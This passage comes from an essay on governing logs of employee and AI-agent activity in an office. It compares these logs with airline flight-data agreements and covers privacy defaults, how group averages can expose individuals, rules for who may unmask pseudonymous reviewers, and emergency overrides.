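Airlines can keep flight data out of appraisals because they have other ways to judge pilots, such as regular simulator tests. An office that keeps its log out of appraisals also needs a substitute, such as having a colleague recheck a random sample of approvals, or managers will keep asking for the log.

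Flight data also has clearer limits. Airlines can agree with pilots on how many g count as a hard landing, but two sensible reviewers may disagree about whether a plumber's invoice looked suspicious. Before an office identifies someone for repeated bad approvals, a second person should confirm that the approvals were bad.

The biggest difference is that pilots have more power than most reviewers. Pilots have licences that take years to earn, strong associations and a regulator that checks the agreement. Most reviewers have none of these. If an office copies the airline's rules without giving anyone the power to enforce them, the rules will have no practical effect.

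### Proposed defaults for coding agents

Hou and colleagues want to record more than a payments office needs. Their schema covers each request's cost, status and retries, the model that answered it, and whether the work produced an accepted change to the software. One purpose is to coach engineers. In their example, a senior engineer needs two or three requests to fix a certain kind of bug, while a junior one averages nine and abandons three attempts. The junior engineer might be giving the agent too much irrelevant material, which a colleague could help with. But a manager could also use the same data to rank the junior engineer last.

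They acknowledge this danger and propose five defaults:

| Default | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection only from developers who opt in, and who can later withdraw | Coaching data about someone who doesn't want it | Gaps, and a sample that may not be typical |
| A minimum group size for every reported figure | A figure that describes one person | No separate results for small teams |
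| Coaching details for the developer, group figures for management | A manager browsing someone's failed attempts | The manager can't offer help unless the developer asks |
| Limits on how long raw session records stay | Old mistakes resurfacing years later | Less material for studying rare failures |
| A ban on using the metrics to rank individuals | Bonuses and dismissals based on retries or cost | One less source of evidence about performance |

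These rules are sensible for coaching, but the first doesn't suit an accountability log, because a fraudster would opt out. The trial by Hou and colleagues covered one small group and didn't test whether the defaults would hold if a manager wanted names.

Some organisations already follow similar rules. TechTarget's *Ethical AI surveillance balances oversight and transparency* describes 5app, a training company whose AI scores people's communication skills in meetings. Employees see their own scores, administrators see only group results, and the company keeps the scores out of performance reviews and discipline. It adopted this policy after staff complained that the system felt like Big Brother.

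The pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) goes a little further in its addendum on software that lets pilots review their own flights. It wants a flight to appear only if every pilot on it has consented, and it forbids comparing a pilot with the airline's average. Hou and colleagues favour coaching people by comparing them with their peers, which would break that rule. The stricter version has some merit, because people will see even a private average as the score they are expected to beat.

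### How a group average can expose one person

Group figures are safer than individual ones, but simple subtraction can undo the protection. Suppose five reviewers average 100 actions each in a week. The manager then gets a second report for the same week that leaves out one of them, perhaps because that person has moved to another team. The remaining four average 90. The fifth person's count is:

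(5 × 100) − (4 × 90) = 500 − 360 = 140

Neither report contained names or individual counts. Dashboards with filters make it easy to work out one person's figures, since a manager can display the whole team, untick that person and compare the results.

A minimum group size of four would allow both reports. A minimum of five would block the second, but the manager could do the same with groups of six and five. The software therefore also has to refuse to report on any group that differs from an earlier one by fewer people than the minimum. To do this, it has to keep a record of what it has already published, and it will sometimes refuse innocent requests from managers.

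Fixed groups are simpler. With a minimum of ten people per group, the claims office could divide its 40 employees into at most four groups, publish one figure for each every month, and offer no filters. But if a team of five handles the injury claims, the office would have to combine that team's results with other employees' results, and the head of claims might not notice that the team was struggling.

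Rounding averages to the nearest ten also helps. A reported 100 could then be anything from 95 to 105, and a reported 90 anything from 85 to 95, so the fifth person's count could be anywhere from 95 to 185. But the manager would miss some real changes, such as a rise from 96 to 104, because both averages would be reported as 100.

Another method adds a small random number to each result, which reduces accuracy more for small groups. If one person takes 50 extra actions, the average rises by 10 in a group of five but by only 1.25 in an office of 40. Enough random noise to hide that person would make the five-person average nearly useless but barely affect the office-wide one. The software should also give the same answer when someone repeats a question, or a manager could ask a hundred times and average out the noise.

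### Four requests at the claims office

| Request | What the requester may see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the £1,840 | The coded entry and the reviewer's explanation; a name only if these don't settle the matter | The investigator opens the entry; the key holder and staff representative decide about the name |
| Investigate payments to a reviewer's cousin | The names behind approvals of payments to one bank account, then up to six months of one person's approvals | The key holder and staff representative, with an outside lawyer to settle a disagreement within a day |
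| Check whether reviewers are overloaded | Cases waiting, reviewers on duty, average wait | Nobody needs to, because this is a regular report |
| Rank staff for bonuses | Nothing about individuals | The written rules refuse it, and the key holder has no power to make an exception |

The first request may not require a name. The investigator finds the entry by claim number and sees that screen version 14 showed no address, which is enough to pay the right customer and get the screen changed. If the investigator wonders whether the reviewer noticed anything odd, the key holder can ask Arkwright and pass on the answer without giving the name. If the answer suggests recklessness, or a regulator wants to question the person who approved the payment, the investigator can ask for the name for that entry only. Arkwright learns of the request immediately.

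In the fraud inquiry, a security investigator submits the request with a written statement of the facts. The key holder starts from the suspicious bank account and reveals who approved payments to it. If five people approved one payment each and a sixth approved eleven, the investigator can ask for more of the sixth person's entries. The key holder can delay notifying that person, who might otherwise destroy evidence. The delay should have an end date, and the key holder should have to justify extending it. The other five should also learn that the investigator saw their names and found nothing.

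The overload report doesn't show any individual reviewer's case count. If the queue is normal but one reviewer has far too many cases, the personal cap still applies, and the reviewer can ask for help. However, the head of claims loses the chance to spot a struggling employee who doesn't ask.

The ranking is not allowed, even if the personnel department promises to use it kindly. To reconsider it, the employer would have to change the purpose of the log, which the law restricts, and renegotiate the rules with the staff. The employer could still pay everyone a bonus if the whole office made fewer wrong payments.

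### Small teams, emergencies and control of the key

Pseudonyms give little protection in small teams. If only three people review payments and just one works on Thursday evenings, nobody needs the key to identify T9QM. UK CAA guidance says that identification is relatively easy in an airline with few aircraft, even without dates, and that this makes a formal agreement on using the data more important.

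AI makes this kind of re-identification cheaper. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), AI agents searched public information to identify people from simulated records of their movements. They succeeded in 72% of the cases where a definite identification was possible, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. The rate for an office log would probably be lower, because a list of approvals reveals far less than records of where someone sleeps and works. But a manager could also use knowledge about the reviewers that a stranger couldn't find online.

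To make log entries harder to trace to a person, the office can show managers the date without the time and keep exact times for investigators. In a team of three, this won't be enough. It is more honest to treat the coded log as if it contained names, let only an investigator from outside the team open it, and give the manager no team-level reports.

Another objection is that the two people with passwords may be asleep when something goes wrong. Suppose agent 7 starts paying the same claim every few seconds at two in the morning. The engineer on duty can cut off the agent without knowing who set the task, because the log identifies the agent and the register shows whom to call. If a thief might be using the employee account behind a code, software can suspend that account without displaying the employee's name.

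Sometimes only the employee knows what they told the agent to do, so the engineer has to reach them. Many hospitals let doctors override the lock on an unconscious patient's record and explain afterwards. The office could let its duty engineer unlock entries in the same way, one at a time. Each override would immediately alert the key holder and the staff representative, who would review it the next working day and question the engineer if emergencies kept occurring just before appraisals.

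The hardest objection to answer is that the employer owns the computers. It can replace the key holder, rewrite the grounds for identifying someone or order an administrator to copy the key. The IFALPA template requires both sides to agree to any rule change and lets either side end the agreement if someone misuses the data. The second password and the nightly fingerprints make it harder to interfere unnoticed, but an employer could still install another system that records everyone's name.

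No arrangement of files can prevent that, and an office without a union or works council has the least protection. Such an office could write the agreement into employment contracts and pay an outside auditor to look for duplicate logs once a year, although the auditor would depend on the employer for the fee. If the employer ends the agreement, the rules should require the key holder to delete every row not needed for an open inquiry or complaint, so that new management can't apply new rules to old approvals.
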